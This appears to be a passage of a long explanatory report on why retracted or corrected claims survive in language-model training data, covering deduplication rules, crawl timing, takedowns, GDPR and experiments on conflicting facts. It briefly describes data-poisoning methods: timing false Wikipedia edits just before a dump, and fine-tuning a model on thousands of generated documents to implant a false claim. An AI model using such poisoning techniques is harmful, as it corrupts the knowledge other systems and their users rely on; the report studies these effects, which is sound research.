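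| Change to a 1,000-word page | Similarity | Chance of a match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20-word banner at the top | 0.98 | almost 100% |
| One 20-word sentence rewritten | 0.95 | almost 100% |
| 29 single words, evenly spaced | 0.75 | 76% |
| 100 single words, at random places | 0.42 | 1% |
| 100 single words, evenly spaced | 0.33 | 0.2% |

The similarity score depends on how widely the changes are scattered, not on how important they are. Rewriting the one sentence that states a trial's result may reverse the meaning of the page, but it leaves the similarity at 0.95. A copy-editor who changes three words in every hundred, however, can cause the software to classify the page as a new document.

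Wikipedia's footnotes have the same effect. When somebody adds a reference near the top of an article, every later reference number goes up by one. In RefinedWeb, Cheng and colleagues found two copies of a passage about the Qing dynasty that differed only in these numbers. The passage has a reference every 30 words or so, so the changed numbers would lower the similarity to roughly 0.7, leaving close to a 50% chance of detecting the duplicate. This may be one reason so many versions of Wikipedia articles survive deduplication.

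However, FineWeb's software groups documents in chains, so if A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C have little in common. The old and new versions of an article that changed gradually could therefore end up in the same cluster if the intermediate versions are in the same batch.

### Which copy stays

When a pipeline treats an unmarked page and its marked version as duplicates, its *keep rule* decides which one stays in the training set. FineWeb keeps one random page from each cluster of duplicates. If a cluster contains the publisher's marked page and four unmarked copies from other sites, the marked page has a one-in-five chance of being kept. The chance would be far lower for something as widely copied as the 5G paper.

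FineWeb also checks for duplicates only within each snapshot. Suppose the crawler captured the stroke trial's page in twelve snapshots before the retraction and in eight after it. All twenty captures can enter the corpus, including the twelve without a retraction banner.

Penedo and colleagues first tried a different rule. They deduplicated all 96 snapshots together, working from the newest to the oldest, so older snapshots lost any page resembling one in a later snapshot. The oldest lost as much as 90 per cent of their text. To the team's surprise, a model trained on the remaining text was barely better than one trained without deduplication.

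To find out why, they took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the text that survived and another on the text the procedure had removed, after deduplicating the removed text within the snapshot. The model trained on the removed text did better. The surviving text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted text, presumably because good pages tend to stay online and so turn up again in later crawls. When the team deduplicated each snapshot separately, they kept 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion, and the scores improved considerably.

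This gives developers a practical reason to keep old copies. But the team judged its choices by benchmarks of common sense, reasoning and general knowledge, such as HellaSwag and MMLU. Few questions in these benchmarks have answers that change when a publisher corrects a page, so a rule that preserved outdated or retracted text would hardly affect the scores.

Other developers made different choices, and three papers each describe one: *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024); *InfiMM-WebMath-40B* (2024), on a collection of mathematical web pages; and *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), on a corpus of European Portuguese.

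| Corpus | Where the software looks for duplicates | What it keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb (Penedo and colleagues) | Within each snapshot | A random copy |
| RedPajama-V2 (Weber and colleagues) | Across snapshots, newest to oldest, exact copies only | Everything, with older copies flagged |
| Japanese web corpus (*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*) | Across snapshots | The most recently crawled copy |
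| *InfiMM-WebMath-40B* | Within snapshots and neighbouring pairs, then by address within a year | For the same address, the more recent capture |
| *Fine PT-PT Web* | Within each collection | One copy, with a weight that grows with the number of duplicates |
| Olmo 3 web data (Ettinger and colleagues) | Across snapshots, but in 32 separate parts | The copy with the latest crawl date |

RedPajama-V2, the successor to the corpus that Cheng and colleagues searched, goes through the snapshots from newest to oldest, but this order does not favour corrected pages. The procedure flags only exact duplicates, and a page with a new banner is no longer an exact duplicate of the old one. Weber and colleagues also supply MinHash signatures for finding near-copies, but leave each user to decide what to do with them.

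The Japanese rule does favour newer captures. It kept less than 20 per cent of the pages collected around 2020. But it has the same weakness as the Olmo rule, because the latest capture may be of a mirror site that never updated its text.

In Olmo 3 the rule has two further limits. Before looking for near-copies, Ettinger and colleagues removed exact copies, keeping an arbitrary one of each text. The copy they kept determined the date used in the next step. If the remaining unmarked copy dates from 2024 and the remaining marked one from 2022, the rule keeps the unmarked one. The team also divided the corpus into 32 parts and searched each part separately for near-copies. If the division was random, two versions of a page had only a one-in-32 chance of landing in the same part, and otherwise both could stay.

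Of these, only the address rule in *InfiMM-WebMath-40B* works however much the text has changed. But it applies only within a single year, so a capture from 2019 and a corrected one from 2023 can both remain, and it does not remove copies at other addresses. FineWeb's developers tried keeping only one document per address across all snapshots, but this removed 71.5 per cent of the tokens and lowered the benchmark scores.

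The weights in *Fine PT-PT Web* are optional, but a developer who uses them will repeat widely copied text more often during training, up to a cap. This would partly undo deduplication for a retracted paper with dozens of unmarked copies.

### What a snapshot happens to catch

A dump or crawl preserves a page as it was when captured. If someone adds a false statement to a Wikipedia article at noon and an editor removes it at one o'clock, a dump made at half past twelve still contains it. A model trained on that dump years later may learn the error, even though it was on the live page for only an hour.

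A Wikipedia dump is unlikely to capture an accidental error or ordinary vandalism that editors fix quickly. With one dump a month, an edit that lasts an hour has about a one-in-730 chance of being captured. But Shi and colleagues found that citations of retracted papers stayed on Wikipedia without a warning for a median of 1,344 days, long enough to appear in about 44 monthly dumps. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues warned that an attacker who can predict when an article will be captured could make false edits just before then, leaving editors no time to remove them.

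Crawls have similar gaps. Common Crawl's collection window lasts a median of 13.1 days, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). It now publishes a new snapshot about once a month, so for more than half of a typical month it isn't collecting pages for any release. The archive therefore misses a false claim that appears and disappears between two windows, but it may permanently keep one that was online for a single day during a window.

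Developers also reuse datasets, which spreads the same old copies of pages to many models. RedPajama's Wikipedia dump dates from 20 March 2023, and Weber and colleagues list OLMo, Snowflake's Arctic and Salesforce's XGen among the models trained on RedPajama data. Olmo 3, which came out in late 2025, also uses Wikipedia text from March 2023. Its training data could therefore include errors that editors fixed in April 2023, more than two years before its release.

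### How long a correction takes to arrive

Even if no old copies existed, a correction would take time to reach a model. The crawler has to revisit the page, a developer has to build a corpus that includes the new capture, and then someone has to train a model on that corpus and release the model.

The first wait, for a crawler to return to the page, varies most from page to page. Common Crawl describes each monthly crawl as a sample of the web and aims to capture only popular pages frequently. *ClueWeb22* (2022) compared the crawls of July and August 2022 and found little overlap between their addresses. About two thirds of the pages in the April 2026 snapshot had been visited before, but the previous visit could have been a month or ten years earlier.

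*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026), a paper by researchers at Common Crawl, models crawling as repeated draws from an urn. Each crawl draws a share $c$ of the pages, and between crawls some pages vanish and new ones replace them. A page can therefore be online for several crawls without being captured. In the simplest case, where every page has the same chance of being drawn, it takes $1/c$ crawls on average to capture a corrected page that stays online. If $c$ were 10 per cent, that would be ten crawls, or about ten months.

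They estimate that a crawl reaches roughly 78 per cent of the available domains, but this figure doesn't apply to pages, because the crawler may fetch only a few from a large site. They also find that about 40 per cent of domains appear in every crawl. A journal's domain may well be one of these while the crawler goes a long time without visiting the page of one obscure retracted paper.

Duplicates can lengthen the wait. Nagel (2017), in *Pages versus URLs, and uniqueness of WAT file entries*, explained that when several addresses had identical content, Common Crawl flagged all but the shortest or simplest one as duplicates and revisited those less often. If the publisher's own page was one of the flagged addresses, a later correction there would have taken longer to reach the archive. (The practice may have changed since.)

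Assembling a corpus also adds delay. FineWeb is one of the more regularly updated public corpora, but *Anti-AI in the Wild* (November 2026) reports that it covers crawls only up to June 2025. A developer who used it that November would miss every correction from the previous 17 months.

For the last stage, Pęzik and colleagues list models' release dates and the cutoffs their developers report. The gap between the two was four months for Claude Sonnet 4, seven for Llama 3.1, ten for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 13 for gpt-oss-120b. These gaps include some of the time spent assembling the corpus, since developers seldom reveal when they finished it.

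If a journal retracted a paper in January 2024, the crawler might not have returned to the page until October. Olmo 3's web data ends in December 2024 and the model came out about a year later, so the notice would have reached the model's users nearly two years after the journal published it. If the crawler had returned in January 2025 instead, Olmo 3's web data would have contained only captures of the page from before the retraction.

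## What does a takedown remove?

A takedown stops later crawls from collecting a page, but anything already collected stays in the crawl snapshots, in the corpora developers built from them, and in the models trained on those corpora. The holder of each snapshot, corpus, or model has to decide separately to remove the claim.

### Later crawls, old corpora and finished models

One advantage of deleting the invented stroke trial, instead of marking it as retracted, is that new crawls would stop collecting it sooner. Common Crawl (2026) says its crawler estimates how fast each page changes and visits pages that seldom change less and less often. A journal article can go years without changing, so the crawler may be slow to pick up a new retraction banner. This delay doesn't matter if the page has been deleted, because there is nothing left to collect.

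A takedown doesn't remove copies on other websites. Gracia also searched FineWeb-2, a multilingual successor to FineWeb, for 1,764 errors that the European Union had officially corrected in its own laws. At least 124 of them still appeared there, and for 113 of those the confirmed copy was outside the EU's websites. Deleting the faulty text from the EU's websites would have left those 113 copies online.

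A publisher can ask each site that holds a copy to remove it, but removal isn't guaranteed. The Internet Archive, which keeps old versions of web pages for the public, asks for the pages' addresses, the period to exclude, and the period when the requester controlled the site. According to its *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?*, it then reviews the request but doesn't promise any particular outcome.

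Corpora that developers have already built from a web crawl are separate files, so removing a page from Common Crawl today would not change C4, which dates from 2019, or any model trained on it.

BREIN's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from a Dutch anti-piracy foundation, describes a case in which a dataset and a language model trained on it needed separate takedowns. The dataset contained illegal copies of tens of thousands of Dutch books, along with news text and subtitles. *Copyright group takes down Dutch language AI dataset* (Sterling, 2024) reported in August 2024 that the person offering the dataset had removed it from a download site under a cease-and-desist order. The model, GEITje-7B, went offline only in January 2025, after BREIN took action against it too. Neither takedown could remove copies that people had already downloaded. BREIN's complaint was about copyright, not accuracy,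 but a false claim in one of those books would have spread in the same way.

### When deleting is worse than marking

Deleting a paper also deletes the page that could have carried the correction. Suppose the crawler captures the stroke trial in 20 consecutive snapshots, and the journal acts after the twelfth. A developer uses all 20 and removes duplicates within each snapshot, keeping one copy at random, as FineWeb does. The table gives the average number of copies that would enter the corpus if the crawler captured every copy every time and the software recognised them all as duplicates.

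| What the journal does | No copies on other sites | Four unmarked copies on other sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 20 unmarked | 20 unmarked |
| Marks the paper, and the label survives text extraction | 12 unmarked, 8 marked | 18.4 unmarked, 1.6 marked |
| Marks the paper, but extraction strips the label | 20 unmarked | 20 unmarked |
| Deletes the paper | 12 unmarked | 20 unmarked |

If other sites have copies, deleting the paper achieves no more than doing nothing. Marking it achieves only slightly more, but the table leaves out the retraction notice that the journal would also publish, which could enter the corpus up to eight times.

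If there are no other copies, deletion keeps eight more repetitions of the claim out of the corpus, whereas marking lets them in with a warning on each. Deletion is therefore better if extraction would have stripped the warnings anyway, or if models tend to learn a claim even from text labelled as false. It is also better if the journal acts before the first crawl, because the claim then never enters the archive.

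Some evidence suggests that labels help models, at least when they are in the prompt. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of EU law and asked which version applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. When each version was dated and labelled as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. This is an easy test because the label almost gives the answer away, and it doesn't establish that a label in training data would work as well. But the result without labels suggests that models can't tell from the wording alone which version is current. After a takedown, the surviving copies of a paper have no label, and there may be no corrected version to compare them with.

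Publishers often have good reasons to delete a page, such as protecting someone's privacy or keeping dangerous medical advice from readers. They can still leave a short page at the same address, as NISO recommends when a journal removes a paper. If that page also explained what was wrong with the claim, a later crawl could at least collect the explanation.

### How Common Crawl handles removal requests

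Common Crawl stores its captures in WARC files, a standard format for web archives. Its executive director, Rich Skrenta, writes in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) that the organisation can't edit these files after publication "without breaking their integrity". When a publisher asks it to remove older material, it instead leaves the addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public tools and indices.

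An index gives the location of each page in the archive. Someone looking up one old article needs it, but a developer building a training corpus can download a whole snapshot and read all its files without it. Skrenta's own description therefore implies that a removal request hides an old page from the person looking it up, but probably not from the developer.

His statement was a reply to Reisner's (2025) article in *The Atlantic*, *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers*. Common Crawl had agreed to remove *New York Times* content and had confirmed a separate request from the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers. According to Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, *The Atlantic* reported that material from both was still available. Reisner also wrote that Common Crawl appeared to be lying to publishers,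 partly because its search tool could show "no captures" for pages still in the archive.

Skrenta denies that anyone lied. He says Common Crawl never described removal as instantaneous or complete, and that a "no captures" result reflects how the index is generated, not what the archive contains. The two sides disagree about whether Common Crawl misled publishers, but they disagree much less about the files. If Common Crawl can't edit the files, they still contain the old articles.

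Other reported removals may therefore not have been deletions. BREIN says that Common Crawl made two million Dutch newspaper articles "inaccessible" after a formal notice. Common Crawl may have deleted them, but Skrenta uses the same word for hiding pages from the index.

Common Crawl has reasons to leave old files alone. Researchers use the archive as a record of what was on the web at a given time, and they couldn't repeat each other's work if the files kept changing. Skrenta also points out that a small team manages many petabytes of data. But cost may be a bigger obstacle than technical feasibility. Tobitt reported in June 2026 that Digital Content Next, a trade body for US publishers, had sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. The trade body alleges that Common Crawl sometimes confirmed it was complying with publishers' instructions, and said only after long delays that the cost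 of solving technical problems had kept it from complying.

Common Crawl (2025) now publishes the requests in an opt-out registry, which it launched that September, explaining that many users of its data didn't know about the legal notices it had received. The registry includes the BBC, *The Guardian*, Reuters and the Associated Press, as well as more than 900 news sites under a single entry from the News/Media Alliance, another US trade association. A developer could use the registry to drop every old capture from the listed sites, but this would remove the publishers' accurate reporting along with any false claims.

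In *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, the News/Media Alliance calls for a warning on the registry, a ban on using the archive for AI, and the removal of archived content whenever a publisher requests it. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter from Digital Content Next. His quarterly update that month, *Common Crawl Foundation* (Skrenta, 2026), mentions further work on the registry but no plan to delete archived pages.

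#### Opting out also blocks corrections

Most of these publishers object to unpaid use of their work, and opting out is a reasonable way to stop further copying. But if a newspaper tells Common Crawl in 2024 to stay away from its site, the archive keeps the articles it collected in 2023 and can't collect corrections published in 2025. The same thing happens when a scientific publisher blocks the crawler through robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers which pages they may visit.

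Such gaps can be hard to interpret from outside. In *Inquiry Regarding Missing Websites in Common Crawl*, Nayak (2025) asked how to find out which sites were missing and since when. Greg Lindahl, Common Crawl's chief technology officer, answered that the crawler skips sites that block it in robots.txt and that users don't directly see which publishers have sent legal letters. Another participant noted that the archive has kept each crawl's robots.txt files since 2016, so users can trace the robots.txt blocks. The registry has since made the legal blocks visible as well. Nobody seems to have measured how many corrections the archive has missed because of these blocks.

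### Withdrawn datasets

Researchers have also studied what happens when a dataset's creators withdraw it. The best-documented cases are image datasets for face and person recognition. These were withdrawn over privacy and other ethical concerns, so they are evidence about how well a takedown works, not about false claims.

DukeMTMC consisted of footage that eight surveillance cameras recorded on Duke University's campus in 2014 without the consent of the people in it. It went offline on 2 June 2019 after reporting in the *Financial Times*, according to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), but the dataset and versions derived from it were still free to download the following year. MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of photographs of well-known people, remained on the file-sharing site Academic Torrents after its authors took it down, and *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset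 Creation* (2020) reports that people were still downloading it there.

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, analysed nearly 1,000 papers to find out how researchers used these two datasets and a third, Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older collection of face photographs. According to the summary of their findings in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), the two withdrawn datasets were still widely available through file sharing and in derived versions, and published papers used them hundreds of times in the months after their withdrawal.

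Derived datasets are a large part of the problem. People take an existing collection, add labels or select a subset, and publish the result under a new name. Arvind Narayanan, one of the three researchers, writes in CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* that at least 20 datasets incorporate and extend Labeled Faces in the Wild. Withdrawing an original leaves its derivatives in place, and their users may never hear about the withdrawal. Text corpora are built from one another in much the same way.

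Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have declined since. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects that used it in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier count. But those four came from a Google search, after a search for the dataset's name on GitHub itself found none, so a different search method could account for some of the drop.

*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that there was still no standard procedure for withdrawing a dataset. Creators often removed their data without saying why or telling people not to use it. The paper recommends leaving a clear notice where the dataset used to be. It gives the example of Tiny Images, a withdrawn collection of small pictures, whose page on Papers with Code warned that the dataset had been retracted and should not be used. Like a retraction notice on a paper,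 this warning reaches only people who visit the page.

*Multimodal datasets* (2021) goes further and argues that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards, because it does little about the underlying problems. The paper examined LAION-400M, a collection of images and captions from the German non-profit LAION. LAION took the dataset's larger successor, LAION-5B, offline in December 2023, after researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found links in it to suspected images of child sexual abuse. In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed.

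A cleaned version gives people a reason to stop using the old one, which a withdrawal alone doesn't. Takedowns are also more effective for LAION-5B than for a text corpus, because LAION-5B contains only the addresses of images, while text corpora normally contain the text itself. If a website deletes a picture, anyone who downloads the collection afterwards gets a dead link. For both kinds of dataset, a cleaned release doesn't change a model that has already been trained on the old version.

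### What the law requires

Most of the requests so far rest on copyright, which gives nobody a right to have a false statement corrected. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people that right, but only for personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. A politician whom a model falsely describes as a convicted criminal can invoke it, but it doesn't cover the claim that a supplement halves the risk of stroke.

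Several of its articles bear on corrections:

- Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Whoever is responsible for the data must take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay.
- Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them rectified.
- Article 17 gives them a right to erasure on certain grounds, for example if the processing was unlawful. There are exceptions, including for freedom of expression and some archiving and research.
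- Article 19 requires an organisation that rectifies or erases data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

Nobody in this chain of copies has a duty to pass a correction on to whoever received the original. Article 19 comes closest to creating one, but it is hard to apply to a public web page because the publisher usually doesn't know who has copied it.

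Regulators also disagree about whether a trained model contains personal data at all. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, in which case people's rights would apply to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, said that regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, and that they could, as a last resort, order a developer to erase a model.

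The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested these rules in two complaints against OpenAI. In the first, filed in Austria in April 2024, a public figure objected that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for him. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, and that it could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by also suppressing other information about him. The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a man who had asked ChatGPT about himself. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, and included correct details about his family and home town.

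OpenAI said the Norwegian complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved accuracy by adding web search. noyb accepted that ChatGPT no longer repeated the murder story, but argued that the false information might still be in the model. Austria's regulator had passed the first complaint to its Irish counterpart, which said in March 2025 that it was still handling the case.

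The claims in both complaints were apparently false from the start, and the model seems to have made them up, so there was no source page to take down. But the complaints raise a question that also applies to withdrawn claims, which is whether it is enough to stop a system from giving a false answer. Under OpenAI's European privacy policy, people can request a correction, but the company says it may not be able to make one in every instance and offers instead to remove their information from ChatGPT's output. Filtering the output this way leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Erasing the claim from the parameters would require retraining or *unlearning*, a set of techniques for making a trained model forget particular material.

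## When the claim and its correction are both in the training data, which does the model learn?

Suppose a corpus contains both the invented stroke trial and text that corrects it. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict both, so to a first approximation the model learns each version in proportion to how often it occurs. Sources, dates and the model's other knowledge can shift that balance. A warning on the false document has less effect than one might expect, at least in the fine-tuning experiments described below.

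### The frequency rule

Imagine that a corpus contains the words "In adults at high risk, the supplement" 70 times. In $n=60$ cases the sentence continues "halved the risk of stroke", and in $m=10$ cases it continues "had no effect on strokes". If the model gives the false continuation a probability of $p$ and the true one $1-p$, its total loss over the 70 cases is

$$-n\log p - m\log(1-p).$$

The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, which means that $n/p = m/(1-p)$ and therefore

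$$p = \frac{n}{n+m} = \frac{60}{70} \approx 86\%.$$

(Sixty is the number of websites that carried the retracted 5G article, before any deduplication.)

Software that picks continuations at random according to their probabilities gives users the false version 86 per cent of the time, but software that always picks the most probable continuation gives it every time. It would do so even with 36 false copies in the training data against 34 true ones.

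The calculation is also too favourable to corrections, because it assumes that the ten corrected texts finish the same sentence in a different way. A typical retraction notice states that the journal has withdrawn the article, and perhaps why, but not what the supplement does. It therefore adds nothing to $m$, however many copies the corpus contains. Instead, it makes the word "retracted" more probable after the paper's title. This is one way a model could learn to report a retraction correctly and still give the finding as fact when nobody mentions the paper.

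In real text, the words before a false claim rarely match the words before its correction. One document may name a journal and the other a blog, or their dates may differ. The model can use any such difference to predict which version comes next, along with what it has learned about strokes and supplements in general. Later training that rewards accurate answers can make the false claim less likely in a chat, even if the model would still complete the retracted paper's abstract word for word.

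### Experiments with contradictory text

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) is probably the closest test of the frequency rule. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. If the frequency rule holds, the models should give the correct solution 50 per cent of the probability.

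The result depended on the kind of error. In one corpus the errors were random, and a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions 59 per cent. In another, a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem, so the wrong answers were as predictable as the right ones. The correct solutions then got 49 per cent, almost exactly what the frequency rule predicts, with the small shortfall due to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast.

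These percentages compare the correct solution with every wrong one that the error generator could have produced. Comparing it with only one would be misleading, because a model can give the wrong solutions more probability in total but spread it over so many that the correct solution is still more likely than any one of them. When compared with a single wrong solution, the correct one was more likely 87 per cent of the time on the 86-million-parameter model.

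Krestnikov also varied the number of wrong solutions per problem. With random errors, the correct solution always did better than its frequency:

| Wrong solutions for each correct one | Share of the correct solution under the frequency rule | Measured share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 45% |
| 4 | 20% | 36% |

When the false rule was consistent, the model usually assigned a higher probability to solutions that followed whichever rule was more common in the training data. When 60 per cent of the training solutions followed the false rule, the model rated the false solution as more probable for 72 per cent of the problems. When 80 per cent followed it, that figure rose to 90 per cent.

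A retracted finding differs somewhat from both kinds of error, because all its copies agree with one another but it isn't usually part of a wider false system. However, people who invent data often make them match what researchers in the field expect to see, so other text may make the false result about as easy to predict as the true one. In that case the experiment with the false rule is the better guide, and the truth would have little advantage beyond its frequency. The comparison is limited because these are small models and most of the evidence is about maths, though Krestnikov also found that models failed to filter out consistent substitutions in Wikipedia text, such as "Japan" for every "France". However, the truth had some advantage over one false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution, and nobody has explained why.

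Learning a correction also doesn't necessarily erase the original claim. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued the pretraining of four models on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half had a second biography that differed in one detail, such as their university. They then compared each model with a version trained without the conflicting biographies.

In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers, the two versions narrowed down their predictions at the same pace until about layer 40. After that, the version with consistent biographies became almost certain of its answer, while the other became less certain as some probability moved to the competing answer. Pham and colleagues suggest that separate circuits may store the two facts. If so, a model could have learned both the claim and the correction, and small differences between prompts could determine which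 one it gives.

### How facts build up and fade during training

The frequency rule describes where training would end up if the model learned its corpus perfectly. In practice, a model forgets much of the trillions of tokens it trains on. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes learning a fact as a series of small gains in the probability the model gives it. Each gain comes when the training text states the fact, then fades as the model trains on other text. The forgetting follows a power law, so it is fast at first and then slows. The paper suggests that models do badly on rare facts because they forget too much between mentions.

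A retraction reported in a single notice is a very rare fact by this standard, and its effect on the model may largely disappear before training ends. The notice's later date doesn't help either, because developers usually shuffle the documents, so the model may be trained on the notice before the paper. But an obscure paper's finding is also a rare fact, so the model may well learn neither.

The same paper found that models trained on duplicated text forget faster. Sixty identical copies may therefore strengthen a claim less than sixty citing papers that each paraphrase it. Second-hand repetition would then matter more than the number of mirror sites, particularly since deduplication removes many identical copies but leaves the citing papers.

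#### Frequency and recall in a real corpus

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, measured the effect of frequency in an ordinary training run. They took versions of an earlier 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, saved at different points in its training on Dolma, and asked them for 1,197 facts, such as the location of France's capital, in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the Dolma documents that contained both the subject and the answer.

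The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was weak after 41 billion tokens of training, 0.95 after about 125 billion, and 0.93 near the end. In English, the model answered roughly 80 per cent of the questions correctly after 209 billion tokens, and another 1.5 trillion tokens hardly improved its score.

Frequency is much less useful for predicting whether the model recalls a particular fact. Liu and colleagues looked for the frequency threshold that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. In English the best threshold was 108 documents, which classified 82 per cent of facts correctly. But the model recalled about 80 per cent of the facts, so assuming that it recalled all of them would have been almost as accurate. In other languages, the model also recalled some rare facts, mainly because it had learned them from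 English text.

The study also doesn't test what happens when repeated statements disagree, because all its facts are true and few documents contradict them. Counting documents that mention two things together doesn't distinguish a claim from a denial, either. For example, this method would count an article explaining that the supplement doesn't prevent strokes in the same way as the retracted trial, because both mention "supplement" and "stroke". The study does support the assumption that repetition matters a great deal.

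#### How much text it takes to change an answer

The fine-tuning experiments by Slocum and colleagues, which included the false baking temperature, give some idea of how much text it takes to displace existing knowledge. The researchers had a language model write up to 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, in support of one false claim. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model typically began to accept the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and less plausible claims took more documents.

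Ordinary retractions don't produce thousands of documents. But the false finding may also appear in only a few places, in which case the correction doesn't have to displace well-established knowledge.

Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. When all the documents were paraphrases of a single text, the model repeated the false claim in answer to direct questions about as consistently as it did after training on varied documents. But varied documents made it much more likely to apply the claim in related tasks, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. If the same is true in pretraining, copies of a retracted paper would be enough to make a model repeat the finding, while reviews, news stories and guidelines that rely on the paper would make the model use the finding elsewhere.

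### Does the source matter?

Two early experiments found that language models can learn during training to favor some sources over others, much as a person reading two conflicting accounts might trust a newspaper over an anonymous post.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented biographies for 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting versions of each in different styles, such as a newspaper article and a novel. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on five texts in each style per person, so that neither version appeared more often. Then they checked which version of each detail the model assigned a higher probability.

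| Styles compared | How often the first style's version was more probable |
| --- | --- |
| Newspaper and novel | 64% |
| Scientific report and novel | 62% |
| Newspaper and social media | 61% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 60% |

The model favoured newspapers and scientific reports, but only slightly. The preference varied a lot by type of detail, with the model favouring the newspaper version over the novel's for 80 per cent of birth dates but only 55 per cent of employers. Another model, Pythia 6.9B, favoured newspapers over social media 77 per cent of the time, and larger Pythia models had a stronger preference.

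This preference doesn't help a model reject retracted papers, since they are also written as scientific reports. A retraction notice is just as formal, so style gives neither an advantage. But if the only text that contradicts a retracted paper is a casual blog post, the preference would favour the paper.

To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues put the names of made-up newspapers in front of the biographies. For some of the people described, they added further texts that mostly agreed with one group of newspapers. The model then also favoured that group for people with no supporting texts. The result was similar when all the biographies cited the same publication and the two groups differed only in volume number, below or above 1,000. If the rest of the corpus tended to agree with later documents, a model could presumably learn in the same way to treat them as more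 reliable.

The preference for newspaper style was also easy to change. It disappeared when the supporting texts agreed equally often with newspapers and novels. When they agreed with the novels nine times out of ten, the model favoured the novels.

A year earlier, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) had found the same kind of learning in *Taken out of context*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots, in which two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting accounts of what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also contained descriptions without a named outlet, and these agreed with TechNews in a fixed share of cases. They then asked the model about the other 20, for which the training text contained only the two conflicting accounts.

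| How often the other text agreed with TechNews | How often the model repeated the TechNews account |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

With 75 per cent agreement, the model followed TechNews far more than 75 per cent of the time. It had apparently learned which outlet was usually right and applied this to chatbots it knew nothing else about. The model only had to recall a description, and early tests of whether it would also act on the more reliable one were inconclusive.

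In principle, a model could learn that papers marked "RETRACTED" are unreliable if other documents in its training data tended to disagree with them. But most later papers that cite retracted work don't mention the retraction, and many of them presumably treat the finding as sound. A model that relied on agreement between documents might therefore learn to give the label little weight.

Newer results suggest that a source's prestige alone has little effect. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their false documents to attribute the claims to famous people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular, and found no clear difference in how firmly the model accepted the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened some results, but it also made the documents more generic. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the earlier ones. The training sets in the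 2023 and 2024 experiments contained two competing sources, which the model could check against other text, while all the new documents in Slocum and colleagues' experiments supported the same claim.

Models' source preferences can also be easy to override. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on conflicting texts in the prompt and found that they preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source could reverse this preference. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, found that no model it tested consistently trusted the correct source. Llama models tended to favour whichever source came first, and GPT-4o often favoured the last. Both studies are only indirect evidence, because they tested how models use text in the prompt rather than what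 they learn in training. But if repetition can outweigh credibility in the prompt, it would be surprising if a single notice in the corpus reliably outweighed many copies of a paper.

Consistency with existing knowledge can also work against a correction. If a model has already learned the false finding from many documents, the correction conflicts with what it learned. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) points out that when later training contradicts a model's existing knowledge, the model can't distinguish a true update from a false one.

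### When the old and the new fact are both there

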